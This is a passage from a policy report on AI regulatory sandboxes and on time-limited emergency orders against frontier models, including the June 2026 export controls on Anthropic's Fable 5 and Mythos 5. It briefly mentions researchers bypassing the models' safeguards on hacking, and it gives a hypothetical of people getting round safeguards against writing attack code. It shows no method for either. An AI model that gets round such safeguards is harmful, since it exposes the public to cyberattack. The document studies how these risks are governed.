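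Half of 31 regulators is at most 15, and regulators whose sandboxes had produced results may have been more likely to reply. They were also judging their own programmes. The rules might have changed without a sandbox, and some policymakers told the World Bank that open discussion with firms was the real cause. The World Bank concludes that it is hard to separate the effects of a sandbox from those of cheaper ways to talk to an industry.

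Individual cases are more convincing, because they connect a test to a particular rule. Malaysia's central bank let firms check new customers' identities by video and facial recognition instead of in person, and in December 2019 it published draft rules for doing so. Kenya's Capital Markets Authority used a test of a lending platform to write guidelines on crowdfunded loans. Thailand's central bank admitted eight financial institutions to test a standard QR code for payments, then allowed five of them to offer it to the public. By the end of 2019 more than 3.7 million merchants accepted these payments, although this also depended on the central bank's existing national payment system.

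There is therefore moderate evidence that sandboxes admit firms that do well and mixed evidence that they help those firms. The only evidence on whether they improve regulation comes from self-reports and individual cases. Allen notes that none of the empirical studies measures the effect on regulation as a whole, or on anyone besides the firms. None of the "indicators of success" in the FCA's 2017 report is a change to a rule.

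A regulator could produce better evidence by listing the rules it doubts before it opens a sandbox, then reporting what happened to each one. Researchers could compare the results with those in Germany, where financial regulators rely on advice and consultation instead of a sandbox.

### Favoured firms and friendly regulators

Allen argues that a regulator running a sandbox is "picking winners", because the firms it turns away have to compete without its help. Clear published criteria reduce this problem, but the World Bank doubts that they can eliminate it. If Hellmann and colleagues are right about the wider industry, rejected firms may gain too, since they can copy what the regulator allowed. This works best when the regulator publishes the terms of each test, because a waiver that only one firm knows about helps only that firm.

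Admission can also work as an official seal of quality. Participants in the British sandbox told the consulting firm Deloitte that admission had made them more credible to investors and customers. Cornelli and co-authors accept that a "stamp of approval" could explain some of the extra capital. Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska go further in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* (2021), using the word "riskwashing" for a regulator making a company's products seem less risky through superficial or narrow imitations of risk assessment.

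One reply is that a seal is useful if the regulator has really examined the product, and safeguards such as the refund guarantees suggest that the FCA's assessment was real. Hellmann and colleagues found that entry doesn't increase fundraising, and if they are right, investors can't be giving the seal much weight. Cornelli and co-authors found that entry does increase it, in which case the seal may be part of the reason. Supporters of sandboxes who cite the extra capital as a success therefore have to take the objection about the seal seriously. Customers are less able than investors to judge what the seal means, and a sandbox can help them by forbidding firms to advertise their admission as approval.

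Allen's most serious worry is that officials who have chosen a firm will want it to succeed. They become "cheerleaders", hear about the technology mainly from the company, and gradually adopt its point of view. They may also be reluctant to share bad news about the firms they chose with other regulators. The FCA says it took part in more than 70 major financial technology events in 2025. That could be a sign of capture, or the FCA may just be trying to understand the industry it regulates.

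Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor whose case for AI sandboxes Allen quotes, thinks that close contact benefits both regulators and firms. He argues that legislation is too slow to keep up with AI, while a regulator can adjust a sandbox quickly and find risks before a product reaches the whole market. The FCA can also reply that promoting competition in consumers' interests is one of its legal objectives. In one FCA sandbox test, a firm sending money to South Africa found that its best rates were 5 to 50 percent cheaper than the best alternative, though the firm made that comparison itself. Allen argues that regulators can learn from firms without relaxing any rules for them.

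A regulator can limit the conflict of interest by having one team help the firm and a second team, which had no part in choosing the firm, decide whether to stop the test and what to publish. Small agencies may not have enough staff for two teams. Germany's central bank and financial supervisor decided against a sandbox partly because promoting competition was not a main part of their job and partly because supporting particular firms could conflict with supervising them.

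## AI sandboxes in the European Union, the United States and Britain

Financial regulators control many of the rules that firms want relaxed in a sandbox, but AI products often fall under several regulators at once. Software that renews prescriptions, for example, may come under laws on medical practice, medical devices and privacy. Whoever runs an AI sandbox therefore has to leave the rules alone, get each agency to agree to relax its own, or have the power to overrule the agencies. The European Union leaves the rules almost untouched, Utah and Texas involve the agencies, and a bill in the US Senate would let a White House office overrule them.

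| Programme | What a participant gets | How long | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU national sandboxes | Guidance, and no fines under the AI Act if it follows the guidance | No fixed limit | A national authority |
| Utah | Relief set out in an agreement, such as time to fix a violation | 12 months, plus one extension of 12 | The state's AI office, with the agencies concerned |
| Texas | Testing without some state licences | 36 months, longer for good cause | The state's technology department and the agency concerned |
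| SANDBOX Act (US bill) | Waivers of federal regulations | 2 years, or 10 with renewals | The agency, then the White House science office on appeal |
| AI Growth Lab (UK proposal) | Relaxed rules in chosen sectors | Not settled when proposed | Not settled when proposed |
| AI Airlock (UK) | Guidance and simulated tests | One round of the programme | The medicines regulator |

### The European Union: guidance instead of waivers

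The AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox or join another state's. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline from August 2, 2026, to August 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

A firm that wants to take part agrees on a plan with the national authority, covering what it will test, how and for how long. Under Article 58 of the EU AI Act, the authority must answer an application within three months, and small firms normally take part for free. The article sets no maximum length for a test, but the length has to suit the project, and the authority can extend it.

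Participants still have to obey the Act, but the authority can't fine them for breaking it if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. They remain liable for any harm they cause to other people. The Act relaxes one rule on data by letting firms that build systems for certain public purposes, such as health care, reuse personal data collected for a different reason, under strict conditions. When the test ends, the firm gets an exit report. The bodies that check high-risk systems must take the report into account, but it doesn't prove that the system complies.

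The EU had less reason to offer waivers than financial regulators did. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) explains that financial sandboxes helped firms cope with rules that weren't written for their products, whereas the EU attached its sandboxes to a new law made for AI. Waivers would also be awkward in a single market, because a system that one country had excused from the rules could go on sale in the other 26. Without waivers, though, an EU sandbox can't try out a different rule, and the same is true of any sandbox that offers only guidance.

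The new deadline leaves little time for sandboxes to prepare firms for the Act. The duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, begin on December 2, 2027. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to answer its first applicants, those applicants will have one month to test their systems before they must comply. The sandbox could still help firms that release products later.

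Spain has moved fastest of the EU member states. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament research note (Marcelin, 2026), reports that Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and that in December the Spanish regulator used that experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. The guidelines may be more useful than the help given to the 12 participants, since any firm can read them. Marcelin cites a count from mid-2025 in which no other member state had a sandbox running. Five were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. That count is more than a year old, so others may have opened since.

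### Why firms might stay away

Ahern expects national sandboxes to have trouble with capacity, coordination and their appeal to firms.

Capacity is a problem because the same national authorities must guide firms, supervise them and enforce the law, for products as different as exam software and medical devices. Article 58 of the AI Act also requires them to keep up with demand for sandbox places, which a small agency may not be able to do.

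Coordination is difficult because each authority interprets the Act for its own participants. Ahern warns that firms may pick the most lenient authority, which she calls sandbox arbitrage. Article 58 requires participation in any national sandbox to have the same legal effects across the EU, so one careless authority could affect all the others. The European Commission published draft common rules in December 2025. Marcelin pointed out in April 2026 that countries had to design their sandboxes and hire and train staff without final rules.

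Firms may also decide that a sandbox isn't worth the trouble, because they would have to show a regulator confidential details of their product and would get neither relaxed rules nor a presumption that they comply. A firm that follows an official EU technical standard does get that presumption, but the standards for high-risk systems are late. Until they arrive, a sandbox may offer the best official advice available.

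### Sandboxes that produce test evidence

A firm can leave a sandbox with good advice while everyone else learns nothing. Some researchers therefore propose technical sandboxes, in which assessors run tests on an AI system and record the results so that other people can use them. Buscemi and colleagues credit the idea to a 2026 paper by Tom Deckenbrunnen, one of their number, and others, and they set out five steps for turning such results into better rules. For software that ranks job applicants, the steps might go like this:

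1. **Map.** Lawyers and engineers turn the Act's duty of accuracy into a test, such as how often the software ranks an unqualified applicant above a qualified one. They write down why they chose that measure and what score would be good enough.
2. **Assess.** They run the test. They also check whether recruiters notice when the software is wrong.
3. **Report.** They publish the results in a common format.
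4. **Learn.** The national authority compares results from many systems.
5. **Adapt.** European bodies revise their guidance, the technical standards or the law.

The scheme doesn't specify which measures or passing scores to use. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing them is the hardest part, and argue that it is too early to set them. They also point out that results may not carry over from one use to another, such as from a bank's chatbot to a tool that diagnoses disease. They have piloted the scheme in two case studies, but the move from national results to European rules is still hypothetical.

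They also want sandboxes to keep negative results. Firms may resist this because they have little reason to let a regulator publish a failed test, and the regulator can't easily require it in a voluntary programme. One compromise would be to publish the failure without naming the firm.

### Utah and Texas

Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024 set up an office that can sign agreements with individual firms. Each agreement limits who can use the firm's product, lists the safeguards and specifies the relief the firm gets, such as a smaller fine or time to fix a violation before the state imposes a penalty. It lasts up to 12 months, and the firm can ask for one extension of the same length. When the agreement ends, ordinary state law applies to the firm again. Federal law applies throughout, because a state can't waive it.

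One early agreement was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers. The office was studying mental health chatbots at the time, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law restricting the chatbots' advertising and the sale of their users' data. Few financial sandboxes have been followed by a new statute on the subject they were testing. The office's wider research probably influenced the law more than one firm's app did.

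In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. This safeguard is sensible, but it can miss rare harm, as the small tests in financial sandboxes can. If the doctors found no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be about 1.2 percent. To learn more, the state would need to keep checking a sample of later renewals.

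The programme is itself temporary. The 2024 law was due to end on May 1, 2025. When the programme was less than a year old and could have produced very little evidence, legislators moved the date to July 1, 2027. The last regular session before then opens in January 2027, when legislators should have a year of results from prescription renewals to examine, if the office collects and publishes them.

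Texas opened its sandbox on January 1, 2026, under a law signed in June 2025. A firm can test an AI system for up to 36 months without some of the licences it would otherwise need, and the state can extend the test for good cause. The firm needs approval from both the Department of Information Resources and the agency whose rule would be waived. During the test, the attorney general can't punish the firm for breaking a waived rule. The state can't waive the law's bans on certain uses of AI, such as encouraging suicide or producing child sexual abuse material. Participants report every quarter, and the department reports to the legislature every year. No test could have run for the full 36 months by December 2026, so it is too early to judge the programme by its results.

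### The SANDBOX Act, step by step

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act on September 10, 2025. It would create a federal programme under the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. The bill's text, in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), a copy from a database of AI laws, sets out how a firm would get a waiver:

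1. **Application.** The firm tells OSTP which federal rules it wants waived or changed, and why the benefits outweigh the risks.
2. **Agency review.** OSTP passes the application to the agency in charge of each rule within 14 days. The agency has 90 days to decide and can ask for another 30. If it misses the deadline, the OSTP director must presume that it doesn't object.
3. **Appeal.** If the agency refuses, the firm can appeal to the director, who has 60 days to decide and can approve the waiver despite the refusal.
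4. **Agreement.** The firm signs an agreement with the director and the head of the agency. It must report any harm to consumers within 72 hours.

The last step could stall a waiver, which has no effect until the firm has an agreement with both officials. The bill has no rule for what happens if the head of the agency refuses to sign. The president can dismiss most agency heads, so few would refuse for long.

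Waivers can cover regulations and official guidance, including regulations that Congress specifically ordered an agency to write, but not statutes. The product only has to use AI "in whole or in part", which could describe most large companies' products within a few years. A chemical manufacturer that used AI to run its plant could apply.

The director can also apply for a waiver. If the agency refuses, the director writes a reply to its objections and then decides whether the reply is good enough. Any firm can ask to use the resulting waiver. The director could therefore suspend a regulation for a whole industry without following the usual process for repealing it.

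If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, a developer could apply to have the minimum requirements for its risk plan waived, because regulations would set them. It would still have to publish a plan, because the Act itself requires one, but the plan might not have to contain anything in particular.

### How long a temporary waiver could last

A waiver lasts two years, and a firm can renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The text from the US Congress doesn't stop a firm from applying again after the fourth renewal. If OSTP opened the programme on January 1, 2029, and a firm got its waiver six months later, the firm could keep it through renewals until mid-2039. With a successful new application, it could then keep the same exemption until the programme ended on January 1, 2041, eleven and a half years after first getting the waiver.

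The programme ends 12 years after OSTP sets it up. The bill doesn't say whether waivers end with it, so a firm that got a two-year waiver in the final month might claim the remaining time.

| Situation | What happens if officials do nothing | Who could change that |
|---|---|---|
| An agency is reviewing an application | The director can proceed as if it had no objection | The agency, by refusing in time |
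| The agency has refused and the firm hasn't appealed | The rule continues to apply | The firm, by appealing to the director |
| Two years are up and the firm hasn't asked to renew | The waiver ends | The firm |
| The firm has asked to renew | The bill still obliges the director to grant the renewal | The director, on one of two grounds |
| A waiver is doing harm, but the firm is keeping its agreement | The waiver continues to the end of its term | Congress |
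| The programme reaches its twelfth year | The programme ends | Congress |

The renewal rule is the main reason these waivers can last a long time. The director "shall grant" a renewal unless the relevant facts have materially changed since the waiver began, or the firm has broken its agreement and can't fix the breach. The agency whose rule is waived has no formal say in renewals. The director decides whether new evidence of harm counts as a material change. Someone who objects to a renewal could challenge it in court.

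Ten years covers parts of at least three presidential terms. A later director who thought the original waiver was a bad idea would still have to renew it. The chance of a mistaken renewal, *r* in the earlier formula, would be close to 1 for any firm that kept its promises and wanted to continue. The two-year limit would protect the public mainly from waivers that firms no longer wanted. By comparison, the duties in the Great American AI Act draft would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them.

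The bill would also help make exemptions permanent. Each year the director would send Congress a list of regulations to repeal or amend because firms had operated safely without them. Committees would have ten legislative days to consider a resolution making those changes before losing control of it, and the House would debate it for at most two hours. Senators could not delay the start of debate, but the bill does not limit the debate itself, so a minority might still block the resolution. The bill has no fast procedure for ending a waiver that has gone wrong.

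The evidence for that list would come largely from the firms. Each would report on its own risks, incidents and benefits at the start, middle and end of its term. The bill doesn't require a comparison group or a measure of success set in advance. The programme's stated purpose is to encourage AI development, jobs and innovation, and the bill doesn't mention finding out which rules work.

### The case for the bill and against it

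Cruz argues that firms need room to try new uses of AI that old rules hinder, and that the US is in a race with China. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he told a hearing that a sandbox is "NOT a free pass", because laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection would still apply. The bill's text partly supports this claim. Customers would keep any existing right to sue for damages, and the firm would have to tell them publicly that it was testing the product. But the government couldn't enforce the waived regulations, and regulations often contain the detail that makes a statute enforceable.

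R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* argues more broadly that legislators should test rules by trial and error, much as firms test products. The institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, cites a 2017 Deloitte survey in which 68 percent of federal regulations had never been updated and 17 percent had been updated only once. This extends the argument for sunset clauses to rules that never had one. The Deloitte figures don't show how many of those rules need updating, though, since a rule about the strength of a ladder may be as good now as when it was written.

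Lawfare describes several rules that business groups asked the government to relax. Transport rules are often written for human drivers, which could hold back driverless vehicles. The people who wrote them probably never decided whether a machine should be allowed to drive, and a supervised trial could help to answer that question. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they refused someone credit, because some AI models are hard to explain. This is a less promising case for a waiver, because a statute would still require lenders to give reasons and the rule protects people precisely when a decision is hard to understand.

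The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* in September 2026. In it, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner call the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" presented as support for innovation. The bill's wide definition of an AI product and the director's power to start applications support that description. The word "unfettered" in their full title goes too far, because customers have a right to sue and written agreements are required.

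Goodwin (2025), in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, argues that exemptions for individual firms let a White House office hand out political favours with little transparency or oversight. The bill does require a yearly report to Congress that names every firm with a waiver and includes the application papers. Britain's financial regulator publishes less than that about its sandbox. But the report would arrive after the decisions, and it wouldn't stop an office that answers to the president from overruling an agency to help a friendly company.

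A letter published by the Writers Guild of America (WGA 2025) makes the simplest objection, that nobody needs a decade for a pilot. Most financial sandboxes test a product for less than two years. Some supporters of sandboxes also want changes. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) argues that the United States needs better-designed ones. An obvious change would be to require the agency's consent for each renewal, and evidence that the waiver had done more good than harm.

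The bill has made no visible progress. AIP's *SANDBOX Act of 2025* (2025), a tracker of science legislation, lists no co-sponsors and no action after its introduction. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. Cruz will therefore no longer chair the committee that would consider a new version.

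A narrower plan has also stalled. The CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill, included "AI Innovation Labs" where financial companies could test AI under looser supervision. In August 2026, 78 civil rights, labour and consumer groups asked the Senate to remove the labs, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026). The groups accepted that firms should develop AI but wanted existing protections to apply. PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) reports that the bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on September 15. That vote was on the whole bill, so it doesn't show what senators think of the labs.

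### Britain: a proposed lab and a working airlock

In October 2025 the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which firms could test AI products with some rules temporarily relaxed. It suggested starting with fields such as health care, transport, professional services and manufacturing. Rules that protect safety, fundamental rights, workers and intellectual property would stay in force. The government asked whether it should run the lab itself or leave that to regulators, and took responses until January 2, 2026.

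That consultation didn't give anyone the power to relax a rule. The lab can't waive a rule set by an Act of Parliament unless Parliament passes a law allowing it to. The government also suggested that successful trials could quickly lead to permanent changes. As with the SANDBOX Act, much would depend on who judged whether a trial had succeeded.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, already runs a smaller programme, the AI Airlock, which it launched in 2024 for AI products that count as medical devices. MHRA staff work with firms and health service experts on questions that current guidance doesn't answer, partly through simulations, but the agency doesn't relax any rules. A firm that completes the programme must still get approval through the normal process before it sells its product.

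The pilot ended in 2025. One of the products tested answers doctors' questions from medical guidelines, and another drafts part of a radiologist's report. Both use generative AI, which can produce fluent but false statements. The pilot identified gaps in how regulators deal with such errors, in how much explanation a doctor needs before relying on a product, and in how to detect a loss of accuracy after a product goes on sale. The MHRA took seven more products into a second round in 2025, and its findings also go to a national commission advising on new rules for AI in health care.

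Offering only guidance may be reasonable for medical products, because regulators can often learn what they need from simulations and old patient records without exposing patients to looser rules.

### Products, not frontier models

All the tests that these programmes have described publicly were of products, some of them built on large language models, and not of frontier models. In the Airlock, for example, officials wanted to know whether an answer matched the medical guidelines, not whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control.

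The EU's national sandboxes are open to AI systems, meaning finished applications. General-purpose models come under a separate part of the AI Act, which the Commission's AI Office enforces. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office set up its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. CMS, a law firm, expected it to open in 2028. It would cover systems that the AI Office supervises, including those that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, so it may be the sandbox that comes closest to covering frontier models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test frontier models under voluntary agreements, without waiving any rules.

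Testing only the product is a problem when the model underneath it changes. If a company replaces the model behind its prescription software halfway through a trial, the doctors' first 250 checks apply to a system that no longer exists. A sandbox agreement can require the firm to report every change of model and repeat the checks after a major one.

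## How to write short-lived emergency orders for frontier models

Audits, reviews and sandboxes take months, but a government that believes a frontier model is about to help someone cause a disaster may have only days to act. It needs a way to stop the model quickly, and the developer needs some protection against an indefinite order. Section 8 of the proposed FRONTIER Act is meant to provide both by keeping each order short and requiring a new finding for each extension.

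### A provisional order, then a final one

The Secretary of Commerce could use these orders only against an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the licensed organisations that assess the largest developers would have to report such a risk within 72 hours, which is one way the Secretary might learn of it.

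An order could restrict a model's development, release or internal use, completely or only for certain users, uses or means of access. It could also apply only while a specific safeguard was missing. Unless it said otherwise, it would extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. Each day of violation could cost up to $10 million, and a willful violation could mean ten years in prison.

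The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. The Secretary would normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if there was no time and would then have to explain why in writing. A final order would need a written finding that sets out the facts. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, officials would have to apply them to the model before the Secretary makes that finding.

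Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. Suppose people have found a way around the safeguards that stop a model from writing attack code. The order could end when government testers fail to get past the safeguards in 1,000 attempts. It could also end when the Secretary is satisfied that the model is safe, but that would give the developer no clear target. The bill allows either kind of condition, but a better draft would require testable ones.

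The Secretary must also lift an order once the risk is no longer imminent, even if the developer hasn't met the stated conditions. A developer can apply to have an order lifted at any time, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

### From day 0 to day 135

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0, and the developer waits until day 10 to ask for a hearing. The bill's text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, sets these deadlines:

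| Day | What must happen | What the deadline guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Congress receives the order and the reasons for it | A secret shutdown |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing or loses the right to one | A late request that delays the final order |
| 40 | The Secretary decides the developer's case | A hearing that drags on while the model stays offline |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it | A long restriction based on a first impression |
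| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it | A restriction that outlives the danger |

If the Secretary issued the final order on day 41 instead, it would lapse on day 131. Each renewal could add up to 90 days, and the bill does not limit the number of renewals. To keep a model offline for a year, the Secretary would have to make a written finding about four times.

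A provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the Secretary decides the developer's case, whichever comes first. A developer that wins its hearing is therefore free of the order within a week, even if the Secretary does nothing more. But the same rule applies when the developer loses, so the time available to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses depends on when the Secretary decides the case.

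| Developer applies | Secretary decides | Provisional order lapses | Time to issue a final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Day 11 | Day 18 | 7 days |
| Day 1 | Day 31 | Day 38 | 7 days |
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 45 | 5 days |
| Day 10 | Day 46, six days late | Day 45 | None |
| Never | No hearing | Day 45 | About 5 weeks |

### Where an order could lapse by accident

The fourth row of that table describes the most dangerous case. The Secretary can't issue a final order while the developer's application is undecided, or after the provisional order has lapsed. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. If the hearing decision comes six days late, the model goes back into use even though it is as dangerous as it was on day 0, and the Secretary can't stop it on the same evidence.

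A missed renewal would have the same effect. The Secretary must make the new finding before the final order lapses. If officials finish it on day 136, they need a new provisional order, which requires different facts. A renewal requires only that the finding reflect the facts at the time, even if those facts have not changed.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a rival bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could use such a power against an imminent catastrophic risk only if the law granting it referred expressly to section 8.

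The ban on repeated provisional orders has a good purpose, since without it a Secretary could string together 45-day orders and never prove anything. Drafters could keep the ban and still allow for a late decision:

> If the Secretary has not decided the developer's application by day 45, the provisional order continues until seven days after the decision, but not beyond day 60. If a final order lapses before the Secretary has decided whether to renew it, the Secretary may issue a replacement order within 14 days, based on a new finding.

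This would make the developer wait up to 15 more days because of the government's delay. The extra wait seems fair when the alternative is to release a model that may be about to contribute to a catastrophe.

### Who checks the Secretary

At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary also decides the case and chooses the hearing officer, if there is one, so the hearing may correct a factual mistake but is unlikely to stop a Secretary who is determined to keep the order.

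Independent review is available only once the order is final. A federal court in Washington can then set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful, and each renewal can be challenged in the same way. The order normally stays in force during the case. The court must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for a ruling, so a 90-day order could lapse before the court decides.

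Courts couldn't review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let it lapse on day 45, no court would consider whether the evidence had justified it. The public might not hear of it officially, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. Congress would know, because it would get a copy of every order within three days, notice within a week of an order ending, and a report on the use of the power at least every six months.

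### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The government has already forced a developer to withdraw frontier models without any of these rules. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter followed reports that researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

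On June 26 a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The controls had no publicly known end date. Mayer Brown describes the letter's legal grounds in detail but mentions no expiry date or conditions for lifting them. The department didn't publish the letter, and such letters are usually private, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that even after the controls ended, it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift them.

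Anthropic had no clear route of appeal. Export regulations generally let a company ask an under secretary to reconsider a decision, but they set no firm deadline for an answer, and the under secretary's boss had signed the letter. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the general law on court review of federal agencies, which makes other arguments harder to bring.

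S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process "grounded in technical facts".

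The FRONTIER Act would have required a stated basis for the order, conditions for lifting it, and usually a chance to fix the problem first. But it might not have ended the restriction any sooner. If Anthropic had requested a hearing on the last permitted day, the decision could have come as late as July 22, three weeks after the real controls ended. An application to lift the order, if filed on the first day, would have been due an answer by June 26. The customer could not have brought its statutory claim in June, because the order would still have been provisional.

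A future Secretary might also be able to avoid section 8. It is the exclusive route only for restrictions based, at least in substantial part, on an imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter instead cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the technology. A Secretary who gave that reason again could claim that section 8 did not apply, and the developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was the real ground.

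Drafters could close most of this gap by applying the same time limits and hearing rights to any federal order that takes a frontier model away from the general public, whatever its stated reason. Export controls can have end dates. Mayer Brown suggests the department could have published a control in a holding category for newly identified technologies, where controls normally expire after a year unless the department extends or replaces them.

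### What yearly renewal did to national emergencies

The best-known American test of renewable emergency powers is discouraging. Becky Little recounts for History.com that in 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including President Roosevelt's 1933 bank emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended those emergencies and made later ones expire after a year unless the president renewed them.

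The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies up to late June 2026. Presidents had renewed 44 of them within the previous 12 months. Twenty-four of those were more than ten years old, and 12 were more than twenty. The oldest, which blocks Iranian government property, dates from November 1979. New emergencies don't need renewal in their first year, so the number in effect is a little higher. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* put it at 48.

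Many of these renewals may be justified, since most of the emergencies support sanctions, and a president who wants to keep sanctions on North Korea has to keep the emergency. But the Act lets a president renew an emergency without checking whether it is still needed, just by publishing a notice and sending it to Congress. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that President Trump extended a national energy emergency for another year in January 2026 without further explanation. In March he renewed the emergency behind his worldwide tariffs, a month after the Supreme Court had ruled that the emergency law he used didn't authorise them.

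| | FRONTIER Act final order | National emergency | June 2026 export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends if nobody acts | After 90 days | After a year | No known end date |
| What an extension requires | A new written finding on current facts | A notice | Nothing |
| Conditions for lifting it | Stated in the order | None required | None published |
| Court review | Of the order and every renewal | Rarely of the emergency itself | Uncertain |

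Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency without the president's signature, but *INS v. Chadha* struck down that power. Congress now needs two-thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto. It did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, with President Biden's signature. The National Emergencies Act also requires each chamber to consider every six months whether an emergency should end, but Congress has mostly not done so. This suggests that the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports will have little effect unless a committee already wants to use them.

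Courts make a bigger difference. Diamond explains that judges often treat the existence of a national emergency as a political question they shouldn't decide, although they do rule on whether a law allows what the president did. A judge reviewing a section 8 renewal would have a written finding to test against the evidence. If the Secretary copied the previous finding and ignored a successful repair, the developer would have a strong case. But judges usually defer to an agency on technical questions, so they might uphold a weak finding with a plausible explanation.

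An accidental lapse matters less under the National Emergencies Act because the president can declare a new emergency. One Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, and it has continued ever since. A 2020 emergency over the security of the electricity grid seems never to have been renewed. In August 2026 the president declared a new one on the same subject in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). The FRONTIER Act makes renewal harder and a lapse much harder to repair.

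Emergency orders for AI would probably not last as long as national emergencies. The sanctions imposed under those emergencies mainly burden foreigners, who have little influence in Congress, while an order against a popular model would immediately anger an American company and its customers. The June controls lasted only 18 days, even though they had no deadline. But a Secretary who lets an order lapse will be blamed if a disaster follows, and will get little credit for ending an order that was no longer needed. The pressure to renew would be strongest for an order against a small developer with few customers to complain.

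Some proposals to reform the National Emergencies Act would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A similar rule for frontier model orders would make mistaken renewal less likely, but a single senator might be able to delay the vote until the order lapsed, as happened with the chemical security programme. Court review of each finding is less likely to let an order lapse through delay, because the order stays in force unless a judge decides against it.

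## How to judge whether temporary rules suit frontier AI risks

An emergency order can hold back a frontier model for a few months. Most other rules have to last longer, and legislators must write them while they know little about the risks. Ziosi and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench a policy that doesn't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

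A temporary rule seems to solve the dilemma, since the legislature can act now and decide again when it knows more. Whether it really does so depends on five questions:

1. Will the trial period show whether the rule works?
2. Can anyone undo the harm if the decision was wrong?
3. Can the rule change as fast as the models do?
4. Who gains if the rule lapses, and can they block its renewal?
5. Does the regulator have the staff and access to learn from it?

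### Which options to keep open

Supporters of light regulation and supporters of strong safeguards both fear a mistake that nobody can reverse, but they fear opposite mistakes.

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, argues for "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and helps industry develop voluntary standards, while companies stay free to try products that no regulator has thought of. The R Street Institute wants legislators to test rules by trial and error, but it also calls federal preemption essential because it worries that contradictory state rules would burden small firms. That is a fair argument for uniform rules, but it is hard to reconcile with trial and error, since preemption would stop many states from running their own experiments.

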